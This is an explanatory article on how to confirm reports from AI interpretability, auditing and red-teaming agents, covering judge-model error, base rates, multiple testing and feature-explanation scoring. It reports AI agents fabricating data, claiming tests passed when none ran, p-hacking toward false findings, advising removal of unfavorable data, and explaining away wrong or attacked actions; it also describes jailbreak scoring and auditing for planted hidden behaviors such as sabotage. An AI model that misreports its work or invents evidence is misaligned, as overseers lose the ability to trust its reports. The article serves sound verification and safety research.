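# Confirming the Findings of AI Interpretability and Red-Teaming Agents

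## What AI investigators report and how a report can be wrong

An AI investigator is an AI agent that studies a model or program and reports what it finds. Some investigators do interpretability research, the study of how a neural network produces its outputs. Some audit models for bad behavior that the developer does not know about. Others red-team models, attacking them to find weaknesses before an outsider exploits them. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work by hand.

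Findings have since become much easier to produce than to check. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million internal features of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would cost about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods. That is too many labels for people to read, let alone test. *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that after several months of using AI research agents, the company found human verification to be the main limit on running more experiments. Developers also base public statements on this kind of work. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its model Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's safety testing, relies on an automated behavioral audit to compare the model's misbehavior with that of another model.

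A report is a claim that an investigator makes before anyone has confirmed it. Some reports are false, and some real faults go unreported.

### Three kinds of report

One kind of report explains a model's internals or its behavior. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A neuron is a single unit of the network that supplies one of these numbers. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits activations into many features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing.

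Some reports describe a model's internals, such as the parts of a circuit, which is a set of components that together carry out a task. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-layer model that computes, at each point in a string, what fraction of the tokens so far were the letter x. A report on this model might state that one component marks every x and another averages the marks. Other reports explain a model's behavior. An example from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is that Gemma, Google's open model, made a particular coding error because the names of the function's parameters misled it. If that is right, renaming the parameters should make the error go away.

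In another kind of report, the investigator claims that a model has a hidden behavior, something it does in some circumstances and does not admit to. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained such behaviors into models, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a particular country. Test models like these are often called model organisms. The experimenter knows which behavior was planted in each one, and so can score the investigator's answer.

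The remaining kind of finding is a vulnerability, an input that makes a system do what its makers meant to prevent. A jailbreak is a vulnerability in a model, such as a role-play prompt that gets a chatbot to give instructions it would normally refuse to give. A software flaw is a bug that an attacker can use. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the Anthropic model of that name, that the company at first kept the model from the public because it would have given attackers working exploits for unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

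When there are thousands of cases, a judge model usually decides whether a jailbreak worked or whether a guess about a hidden behavior was right. A judge model is a language model that reads the output and grades it. Depending on the grading rules, a run can count as a success even if it includes false reports. In AuditBench, the investigator ends with ten guesses about the planted behavior, and the judge model counts a success if any of them fits, so a successful run can contain nine false guesses.

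### How an investigator works

The investigator is a language model running in a loop with tools. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses Claude Opus 4.1. The agent starts with one component of a known circuit, some prompts and first measurements. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests new experiments. For example, it might ask to swap the component's output on one prompt for its output on another, to see whether this changes the answer of the model being studied. An outside program runs the experiments and returns the results. The run ends when the agent states a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments, after an average of 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls. The agent then reports briefly what the component does and summarizes the evidence.

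So the agent itself decides when the evidence is good enough. Khan and colleagues added a stricter step to their loop. Before testing a hypothesis, the agent must write down which result would refute it, and a refuted hypothesis must be revised. The stronger models usually started from hypotheses that fitted their observations, but then wrote incomplete test plans and code that crashed. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans of the four models, yet only 52% of its attempts to run code finished without an error.

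### From neuron labels to auditing agents

Researchers first used language models to investigate language models in red-teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write half a million questions for a chatbot and used a small language model as a classifier to pick out offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%.

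Interpretability followed a year later, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain neurons in other language models. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and acknowledged that the vast majority of these explanations scored poorly. GPT-4 only described patterns in the data it received and ran no experiments of its own.

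*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced an "automated interpretability agent" that chose its own inputs, observed the outputs and revised its description. The researchers tested it on functions whose rules they had written, and the best agent failed to describe 48% of them adequately. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) gave an agent the tools that human researchers use. To study a neuron in an image model, it could generate pictures, edit them (for instance, by swapping a bow tie for a plain shirt) and measure the neuron's response. Its descriptions often predicted neurons' behavior about as well as human experts' descriptions did. It still needed a person to steer it away from confirmation bias and conclusions based on a handful of images.

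In 2025, investigations widened from single components to whole models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) presents three agents: one that investigates a model for hidden goals, one that writes behavioral tests and one that surfaces worrying behavior in conversation. Anthropic used them when testing Claude Opus 4 before its release. *ANCHOR* (2026), which extends the approach to agents that do harmful work on request, describes two other tools from 2025. Petri has an auditor model invent scenarios, simulate the results of tool calls and converse with the target, while Bloom examines one chosen misbehavior in more depth. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent picked out three sabotaging models and left two benign ones unflagged.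 The benign models matter because an auditor who accused every model would also have caught the three saboteurs.

### Five ways to fail

A report can describe something that does not exist. Goodfire found its research agents "biased toward optimism". One agent that could not download a dataset made up data and drew the trend it expected to see. Others focused on the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result, or accepted 100% accuracy at face value when it was caused by a bug.

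A report can also identify a real phenomenon but explain it wrongly. OpenAI points out that a neuron that activates on periods might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. A label based only on the text that activates the neuron cannot distinguish between these explanations. Human researchers make this mistake too. They had labelled one attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, as a "previous-token" head in a small model called Pythia-160M. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this label, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary text samples. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label therefore describes a real pattern but overstates how consistently the head follows it.

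A report can also be true but matter less than it seems to, because the fault is rare, harmless or confined to the test. When Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a question-writing model for drawing offensive replies from a chatbot, it succeeded more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. The model had found one weak spot and used it repeatedly, so the 40% figure doesn't estimate how many different faults the chatbot had or how often a user would meet one. Similarly, a model that cheats a fictional company in an auditor's simulation did produce that text, but the result doesn't show whether it would cheat a real company. A jailbreak that yields only what any encyclopedia prints is also real, but gives little cause for concern.

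The judge may be wrong. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier can flag many harmless replies, in which case it is useful only for picking candidates for people or other classifiers to examine. They considered it worse for a classifier to miss harmful replies. Lowering its threshold catches more of those but also flags more harmless ones. Khan and colleagues addressed judge error by using two judge models and keeping the lower score, reasoning that crediting a wrong explanation does more damage than underrating an incomplete one. When they compared the judges with people on the quality of component descriptions, agreement was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but it is based on only 17 components.

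Finally, an investigator can miss a real fault. The agents that Schwettmann and colleagues tested tended to find a function's general rule and overlook its exceptions. One type of function in their benchmark returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia, and an agent that never tries an Asian country will confidently give an incomplete description. A hidden behavior with a narrow trigger can be missed in the same way. According to *ANCHOR*, existing auditor models either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to get the target to do harmful work, which makes the target seem safer than it is. Rott Shaham and colleagues warned that a behavior may be present even if their agent finds no evidence of it. A missed fault leaves no claim to check, so measuring misses requires test models with planted behaviors.

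### Why fluent wording proves nothing

Language models write well whether or not what they write is true. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, using an agent they built to track electricity demand on the German grid and adjust generation. The agent keeps an explicit numerical estimate of demand, so an experimenter can see exactly how far off it is at every step. At each hourly step, a language model received the agent's previous estimate, the new reading, the updated estimate, the forecast and the chosen action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action to an operator. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini in turn.

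To simulate an attacker with control of a sensor, 600 megawatts (MW) were added to every reading for ten consecutive hours. The agent's estimate drifted by as much as 490 MW, about 0.9% of grid capacity. None of the 30 explanations gave a warning, which was defined as pointing out a mismatch between the reading and the earlier trend, calling the reading suspect, or advising a check before acting. In the tenth hour, GPT-4o wrote that demand of 52,780 MW had edged above the forecast of 52,300 MW, and called the extra generation "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick". True demand was 52,180 MW, which was below the forecast, so there was no excess demand for the extra generation to meet.

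Another test used hours when the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction even though its own planner ranked an opposite move higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The explanations cited the right numbers but presented the mistake as caution about cost or as smoothing of demand.

The zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Raval and colleagues tried only one size of corruption, and the agent's ordinary error was already 403 MW, so a drift of 490 MW may be too close to the noise for any observer to detect. Running a simple statistical detector for comparison would have helped settle this, but they did not do so. Each prompt covered a single step, so the models did not have the ten-hour pattern, and 30 sentences about one episode provide much less evidence than 30 independent trials. The evidence from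 the wrong actions is weak because the prompt had the model explain why the agent chose its action and leave out the math, which is close to ordering a justification. Raval and colleagues also kept no adequate record of how they selected the 20 cases. A better prompt might well have produced warnings. But the sentences read as smoothly when the data were corrupt or the action was wrong as they did in normal operation, so a reader could not use the wording to tell whether the content was true.

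An AI's confidence in an explanation is a weak guide to whether the explanation is correct. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

The grid explainers had no tools, so they could not check anything. An investigator that runs experiments can check its claims, but its written explanations deserve no more trust. The agent that Karvonen and colleagues built runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior it tries to explain, and a separate judge model then reviews them. The researchers call the explanations "often compelling" but assume that many are partly wrong or leave out something important. They score only the experiments, in which they edit a prompt, rerun the model and count how often the behavior comes back.

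## Turning a report into a testable claim and estimating its odds of being true

A false report can be as convincing as a true one, so the first step in confirming a report is to rewrite it as a claim that new data could contradict. "The model is deceptive about tools" doesn't specify a situation or a frequency, so nothing the model did next would count against it.

### Writing the claim down

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes examples from patterns, which need different evidence. One transcript in which a model misstates what a tool returned is an example, and reproducing it is enough to confirm that it can happen. Many vulnerability reports need little more. A pattern is a tendency for one kind of input to produce one kind of output, and hand-picked transcripts don't establish one. Madras and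 colleagues test a pattern by stating its opposite, the null hypothesis. One of their null hypotheses is that a model asked to summarize a famous novel goes over 100 words at most 20% of the time. They count the pattern as a discovery only if the model's outputs make the null hypothesis implausible.

Suppose an auditing agent has found a few conversations in which a coding assistant told the user that the tests had passed, when in fact the tool that runs the tests had crashed. Before anyone collects new data, the claim could look like this:

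| What to write down | Example |
|---|---|
| Behavior | The assistant tells the user that the tests passed, although no test ran |
| Model | One exact version, with its system prompt and settings |
| Inputs | A random sample of 200 coding requests that the agent has never seen; the test tool crashes in all of them |
| Rate | More than 10% of conversations |
| Baseline | The same 200 requests with a working tool and passing tests, where the judge model should flag nothing |
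| Rival explanations | The assistant overlooked the crash in a long log; the judge model read "should pass" as "passed" |
| Result that counts against the claim | Fewer than 28 such conversations, or a rate no higher than the baseline |

The number 28 comes from the binomial distribution. If the true rate were 10%, 28 or more of the 200 conversations would show the behavior only about 4% of the time. If the true rate were 20%, the count would fall short of 28 about 1% of the time. With 100 conversations, the cut-off would be 16, and the count would fall short about 13% of the time at a true rate of 20%. The right sample size therefore depends on the smallest rate worth acting on and how often it is acceptable to miss it. Even with 200 conversations, the count would usually fall short if the true rate were 12%, so a failed test means that the effect is either small or absent.

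The rival explanations need their own tests. If the false statements disappear when the crash message appears by itself on the last line, the assistant was careless with long logs. That is still a fault, but the report was wrong to call it "deceptive".

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, gives a longer template. It covers the exact model identifier, the full text of every prompt, the judge model's version and instructions, the rule for handling refusals and garbled replies, and the history of pilot runs. The exact identifier matters because providers update models without changing their names. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one is legitimate, but readers need to know about it. Vaccaro shows why with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model,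 prompt and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse, so a researcher who was free to choose the combination afterwards could have reported either.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, already requires the information in the last row of the table. A model report must state which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

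Choosing the wrong baseline can make a meaningless finding look real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found "social" activity in a dead salmon. The paper does the same with an untrained language model whose weights are random. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations beat chance. Correcting for the number of correlations tested should remove the correlations. But because the classifier beat chance even on a random network, an explanation of a trained network has to beat the same analysis run on a random one.

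### From a flag to a probability

Once the claim is precise, a check can test it, and the check will sometimes be wrong. Three numbers determine how much a positive result is worth. The base rate p is the share of cases in which the fault is real. The sensitivity s is the share of real faults that the check reports. The false-positive rate f is the share of cases without the fault in which the check reports one anyway. The precision, or share of reports that are true, is then:

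precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, came to this formula after their automated red-teaming system reported many successful jailbreaks. When they read the transcripts, they found that most were refusals. The scoring program had counted them as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase. The researchers estimated that such keyword scorers have a sensitivity of roughly 0.9 and a false-positive rate of roughly 0.3, and assumed that 5% of attacks succeed.

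Out of 1,000 attacks, then, 50 succeed and 950 fail. The scorer flags 45 of the 50 and 285 of the 950. Of these 330 flags, 45 are real, so precision is about 14%. About six in seven reported jailbreaks are false, even though the scorer catches 90% of real ones.

A second check, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, can then screen the 330 flags. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it keeps about 40 of the 45 real jailbreaks and about 14 of the 285 false positives. This raises precision to about 74% but lowers the share of real jailbreaks caught from 90% to 81%.

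The same calculation is easier in odds. Dividing s by f gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds that the fault is real. The ratio is 3 for the first check and 18 for the second, so two positive results raise the odds from 1 to 19 to 54 to 19, which is again 74%. Noumi and colleagues use a weaker second check in their example (s = 0.85, f = 0.1) and get 57%. All of these figures are predictions from assumed error rates. Measured rates for judge models appear later, in the discussion of jailbreaks.

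Many tools record an attempt as a failed attack when it can't be scored, for instance because the provider blocked the reply or the call failed. Noumi and colleagues consider this a more serious defect than noise. Blocked replies are more likely than most to come from attacks that were working. If 40% of successful attacks and 10% of failed ones can't be scored, recording them all as failures lowers the scorer's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.54 and its likelihood ratio from 3 to 2, which makes the target look safer than it is. Noumi and colleagues recommend a third verdict, "unscoreable", which readers can count for themselves.

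### When two checks make the same mistakes

Precision rises to 74% only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's errors. If the second check copies the first verdict in one case out of five and is otherwise independent, precision is 38%. If it copies half the time, precision is 22%, and if it always copies, precision is 14%, the same as after the first check alone. Copying in just one case out of five causes most of this drop because the false flags so heavily outnumber the real ones.

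When the same model family writes a report and judges it, the judge will probably repeat the investigator's mistakes, such as taking a refusal for a jailbreak. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models acting as judges also inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

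Switching to another company's model helps less than one would hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which means that when one is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 8%. Across the six leading models they tested, errors correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Kim and colleagues found more overlap within companies, but the difference was small compared with the overlap shared by all models. Both studies also found more overlap among the more accurate models, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

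Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families that were deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With r at 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Part of that gap may come from ambiguity, since people disagree strongly on a third of the sentence pairs and "right" meant matching the majority view of 100 annotators. But the formula also gave only 2.0 independent judges on an ordinary benchmark of preferred answers, so ambiguity can't be the full explanation.

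The better remedy is a second check that uses different evidence. In the coding example, a short script can look in the tool's log to see whether any test ran, and its result doesn't depend on how convincing the assistant sounded. Noumi and colleagues suggest changing the provider, changing the type of evidence, or using a rule-based test of something the first model can't fake. Given what Hossain and colleagues found, changing the provider is the weakest of these options. A different type of grader isn't guaranteed to catch the first one's errors either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialized grading models and ordinary language models made many of the same errors.

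Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the overlap on a small set of examples with trusted labels. For a two-step check, these should be harmless cases that the first check has already flagged. The false-positive rate for the second step is the share of these cases that the second check also flags. The second check's false-positive rate on ordinary harmless cases will usually be lower, so using it would overestimate precision.

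### Where a base rate can come from

Usually nobody knows p. The most direct substitute is the investigator's track record. If people check a random sample of 40 earlier reports of the same kind and 6 hold up, then about 15% is a fair starting estimate for the next one. That figure is already a precision, so it replaces the first step of the calculation, and only later checks should raise it. If none of 20 earlier reports held up, an estimate of zero would be too pessimistic. A standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 22, or about 5%.

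Another method estimates the base rate p from q, the share of cases that the check flags. Rearranging the definitions gives p = (q − f) / (s − f). In the jailbreak example q is 33%, and the formula correctly returns 5%. But when faults are rare, small errors in f can change the estimate a lot. If the false-positive rate were 0.27 instead of 0.30, the same 33% would imply a base rate of almost 10%, and at 0.32 it would imply less than 2%.

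Test models with planted behaviors can provide estimates of s and f, but not a base rate, because the experimenter decided how many of them would be faulty. For a secret loyalty in a commercial model, there may be no sensible estimate of p, and it is then better to report precision for a range of values. With the two independent checks above, precision is 35% if p is 1%, 74% if p is 5% and 93% if p is 20%. The dispute about p matters only if the decision would differ across these three values, and in that case another independent check is probably more useful than further argument.

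### Why long searches produce false findings

Investigators try many hypotheses and report the best one, but so far we have treated each report as a single claim tested once. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one, as *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) calculates. A hundred tests have a chance above 99%.

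Reporting only the best result also exaggerates the size of the effect. If an agent runs 50 prompts 20 times each, and every prompt makes a model misbehave 10% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one prompt will produce misbehavior in five or more of its runs. The agent can then report a prompt that "works" 25% of the time, even though its true rate is 10% and a rerun would probably produce a lower figure.

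In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested how often agents report false findings in data analysis. They simulated trials of a job-support program that had no effect on anything and asked agents for one compelling, defensible finding. A single test chosen in advance would come out significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of cases and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, and the highest rate among the four agents was 98%. Asking for a compelling finding encourages false positives, but so does telling an agent to find out what is wrong with a model.

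Some of the agents corrected for multiple tests without being told to, but this didn't solve the problem, because a correction needs a list of the candidate tests and the agents drew up that list after looking at the data. Reading the final report doesn't reveal much either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different assigned personas often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, yet 86% of their reports passed a methods review by AI and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. Each analysis was defensible on its own, but the agent's choice of which one to report was the problem. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes the same problem in the workplace, where an agent advised people running product experiments to remove readings from unfavorable days.

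The usual remedy is to split the data. In the exploratory part, the investigator may try anything. It then fixes a short list of hypotheses, and someone tests them on data that wasn't used to choose them. Only the hypotheses on the short list need a correction for multiple testing, however many ideas the investigator tried earlier. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of hypotheses, so ten hypotheses each need a p-value below 0.005. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. With ten hypotheses and a 5% limit, the hypothesis with the smallest p-value qualifies if that value is below 0.005, the two with the smallest qualify if both values are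 below 0.01, the three with the smallest qualify if all three are below 0.015, and so on. The method accepts the longest list that qualifies.

Madras and colleagues tested this on five kinds of AI investigator, with tasks such as finding out when an image model draws mostly right-handed people. Without statistical testing, the five kinds had false discovery rates of about 0.4 to 0.95. The researchers then gave each investigator half of its queries for exploring and used the other half to test its hypotheses on fresh outputs. They selected findings using e-values, which work like the winnings of someone who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis. E-values remain valid when hypotheses overlap, as an investigator's usually do. With ten hypotheses and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 100, while five findings need at least 20 each.

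On the text tasks, the average false discovery rate fell to 2% or less. On the image tasks it fell to between 7% and 19%, a large improvement but not always within the 10% target. The investigators also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average from the same number of queries. The researchers' method, DISCO, avoids much of that loss by choosing during the search which hypotheses get more queries and correcting for the number of hypotheses it actually tested. It made about seven true discoveries per run, compared with two or three for the best-known design (an investigator agent that keeps a research log) with the split and correction added. Almost none of DISCO's findings were false. To decide which discoveries were true, the researchers tried to replicate each one with 100 new queries. The behaviors were harmless and easy to count, such as recipe length and the color of cats, so a hidden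 behavior with a rare trigger would be a harder test. The researchers also warn that a pattern may hold only for prompts written in the same way as theirs.

When an agent has already used all the data to choose its analysis, Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent many times on random subsamples. If it picks its original analysis more often when the subsample favors that analysis, they raise the p-value in proportion. In one reanalysis of data on immigration and welfare, an agent was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant, a factor that would turn a p-value of 0.03 into about 0.07. The method fails if the agent rarely chooses the same analysis twice, which is likely under the open-ended briefs that auditors usually get. Splitting the data is the better default when the subject is a model that anyone can query again, because fresh outputs are easy to get.

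A written analysis plan can't prove that researchers hadn't already seen the results when they wrote it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests registering an analysis for a model that hasn't been released yet, so that nobody can have tried the analysis on it. That suits research that uses a language model as an instrument. A claim about one particular model can't be tested on a later one, but a second party can withhold a set of inputs until the claim is final.

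### What a clean result rules out

Many checks end with no events at all: no harmful replies, or no false alarms on the negative controls. If the true rate is u, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − u)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for u gives the 95% upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates upper limits on a model's rate of harmful replies when public benchmarks produce none. The limit is 0.57% after 520 prompts and 0.14% after 2,100. At either rate, a model used millions of times a day could give thousands of harmful replies. If a model's true rate is 0.1%, a benchmark of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of producing no harmful replies.

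The same formula gives the sample size needed to rule out a given rate. Ruling out a rate above 10% takes 29 trials with no events, above 5% takes 59, above 1% takes 299, and above 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single event in n trials raises the upper limit on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a plan should include enough trials to allow for one or two events.

The same limit applies to a check's false-positive rate, though people often forget this. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation procedure raised no false alarms on 20 negative controls. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, below the 20% set beforehand as acceptable. Whether 13.9% is low enough depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 0.9, a check with that false-positive rate would have a precision of only 25%, so about three out of four reports it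 confirmed would be false.

All of this assumes independent trials from the population that the claim is about. A thousand runs of one prompt are strong evidence about that prompt but weak evidence about others. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers and found that their counts meant different things. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, each with 30 attempts, while Google's allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these numbers can be used directly as n in the formula, and a "0%" reported without a count supports no upper limit. Even a valid limit covers only inputs like those in the sample. Attackers don't choose inputs at random, so a failure rate of one in a million doesn't protect against an attacker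 who knows which input causes the failure.

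## Checking explanations of neurons and features on unseen data

An explanation of a neuron or feature is one of the easier reports to test, because it predicts activity on any text the model could read. If a feature responds to mentions of watermelon, it should be active on new texts that mention watermelon and inactive on the rest. Researchers have automated this test, and most evaluations of SAEs now rely on its scores.

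### Three steps and three scores

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used version, which EleutherAI released as the software library Delphi. The method first runs the model being studied on 10 million tokens of web text and records where each feature is active. For each feature, a second language model, the explainer, is then given 40 short excerpts with the active tokens marked and prompted to describe the common pattern. A judge model receives this explanation and excerpts the explainer didn't see, and predicts where the feature is active in them.

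The judge's task depends on the scoring method. In simulation, which OpenAI introduced for neurons, the judge predicts how active the feature is at every token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In detection, the judge only decides whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

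Researchers usually report detection and fuzzing scores as accuracy or as AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a random activating excerpt above a random non-activating one. When both kinds of excerpt are equally common, guessing gives 50% on either measure, and the two measures are equal if the judge answers only yes or no.

Simulation costs at least five times as much as fuzzing or detection. Paulo and colleagues had people rate explanations of 81 features. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, because an explanation that names the right tokens but the wrong contexts can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

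### A precise explanation that misses half the texts

Suppose a feature is active on phrases that mean "until now", such as "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The explainer happened to see mostly one of them and wrote: the phrase "so far". A detection test with 100 activating and 100 random non-activating excerpts might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Excerpts | Number | Is the feature active? | Judge answers yes |
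|---|---|---|---|
| "So far", meaning until now | 50 | Yes | 50 |
| "Thus far" or "to date" | 50 | Yes | 0 |
| "So far away" | 2 | No | 2 |
| Unrelated text | 98 | No | 0 |

The judge answers yes 52 times and is right 50 of those times, so precision is 96%. But it identifies only half of the activating excerpts, so sensitivity is 50%. Overall accuracy is 74%.

The same explanation can score very differently on different excerpts. If "so far" produces the strongest activations and the tester uses only the strongest excerpts, 95 of the 100 might contain it, which would raise accuracy to 96.5%. If instead half of the non-activating excerpts are near misses such as "so far away", accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

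Paulo and colleagues observed the first of these effects in real features. Explanations written from the strongest examples were concise and specific but worked less well on weaker activations. Testing only on the strongest examples would have missed this.

Testing an explanation on random negatives also reveals little about its precision in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical SAE feature activates on fewer than 0.01% of texts. At a base rate of 0.01%, an explanation with a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of about 5%. But a sample of 100 random negatives would contain no false positives 90% of the time.

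The pipeline can also miss texts that fit the explanation but leave the feature inactive, because it takes its positive examples from texts that activated the feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such texts by giving 15 activating excerpts per feature to GPT-4.1-mini and asking it to write ten new ones like them. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer.

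Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini doesn't explain this, because people in a blind comparison rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. The 82 features are only 6% of the total, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded about four-fifths of the features they sampled because they were rare or stopped responding when the text was shortened. A feature labelled "harmful requests" that misses half of all harmful requests would be a poor way to detect them, even if its label scored well.

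All three scores measure when a feature is active, not what it does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. Its explanation had a detection score of only 0.6, because the texts that activate the feature have no simple pattern in common. They propose scoring explanations of such features separately, by changing a feature's activity and measuring how well its explanation fits what the model then writes.

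### Random networks as a control

A correct label can still reveal nothing about what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues compared trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, with copies whose weights were random. They trained SAEs on both versions of several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and ran 100 features from each SAE through the pipeline. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance in a further control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the judge wasn't simply approving everything.

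The individual features suggest why random networks score so well. Even with random weights, the same word produces similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "papers" or "trainers", and a judge can easily confirm its label. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while most features in random models kept responding to only one or a few tokens.

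The researchers conclude that average scores can't show whether an SAE has found anything the model learned. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing. They tested only one family of models, and the gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller ones. Whether a comparison with a random network is necessary depends on the claim. It is needed to show that the model has learned a concept of academic publishing, but not to show that a feature is active on the word "papers".

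Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE instead of the model. They fixed these parts at random values, or kept them close to random starting points, and trained the rest on real activations from Gemma 2 2B. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of making targeted edits to the model's behavior, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

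This control is only partly random, because in the version that did best on interpretability, each feature's direction could still turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. The experiment with artificial data is more convincing because the researchers had created the true features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth design recovered 43% of the features.

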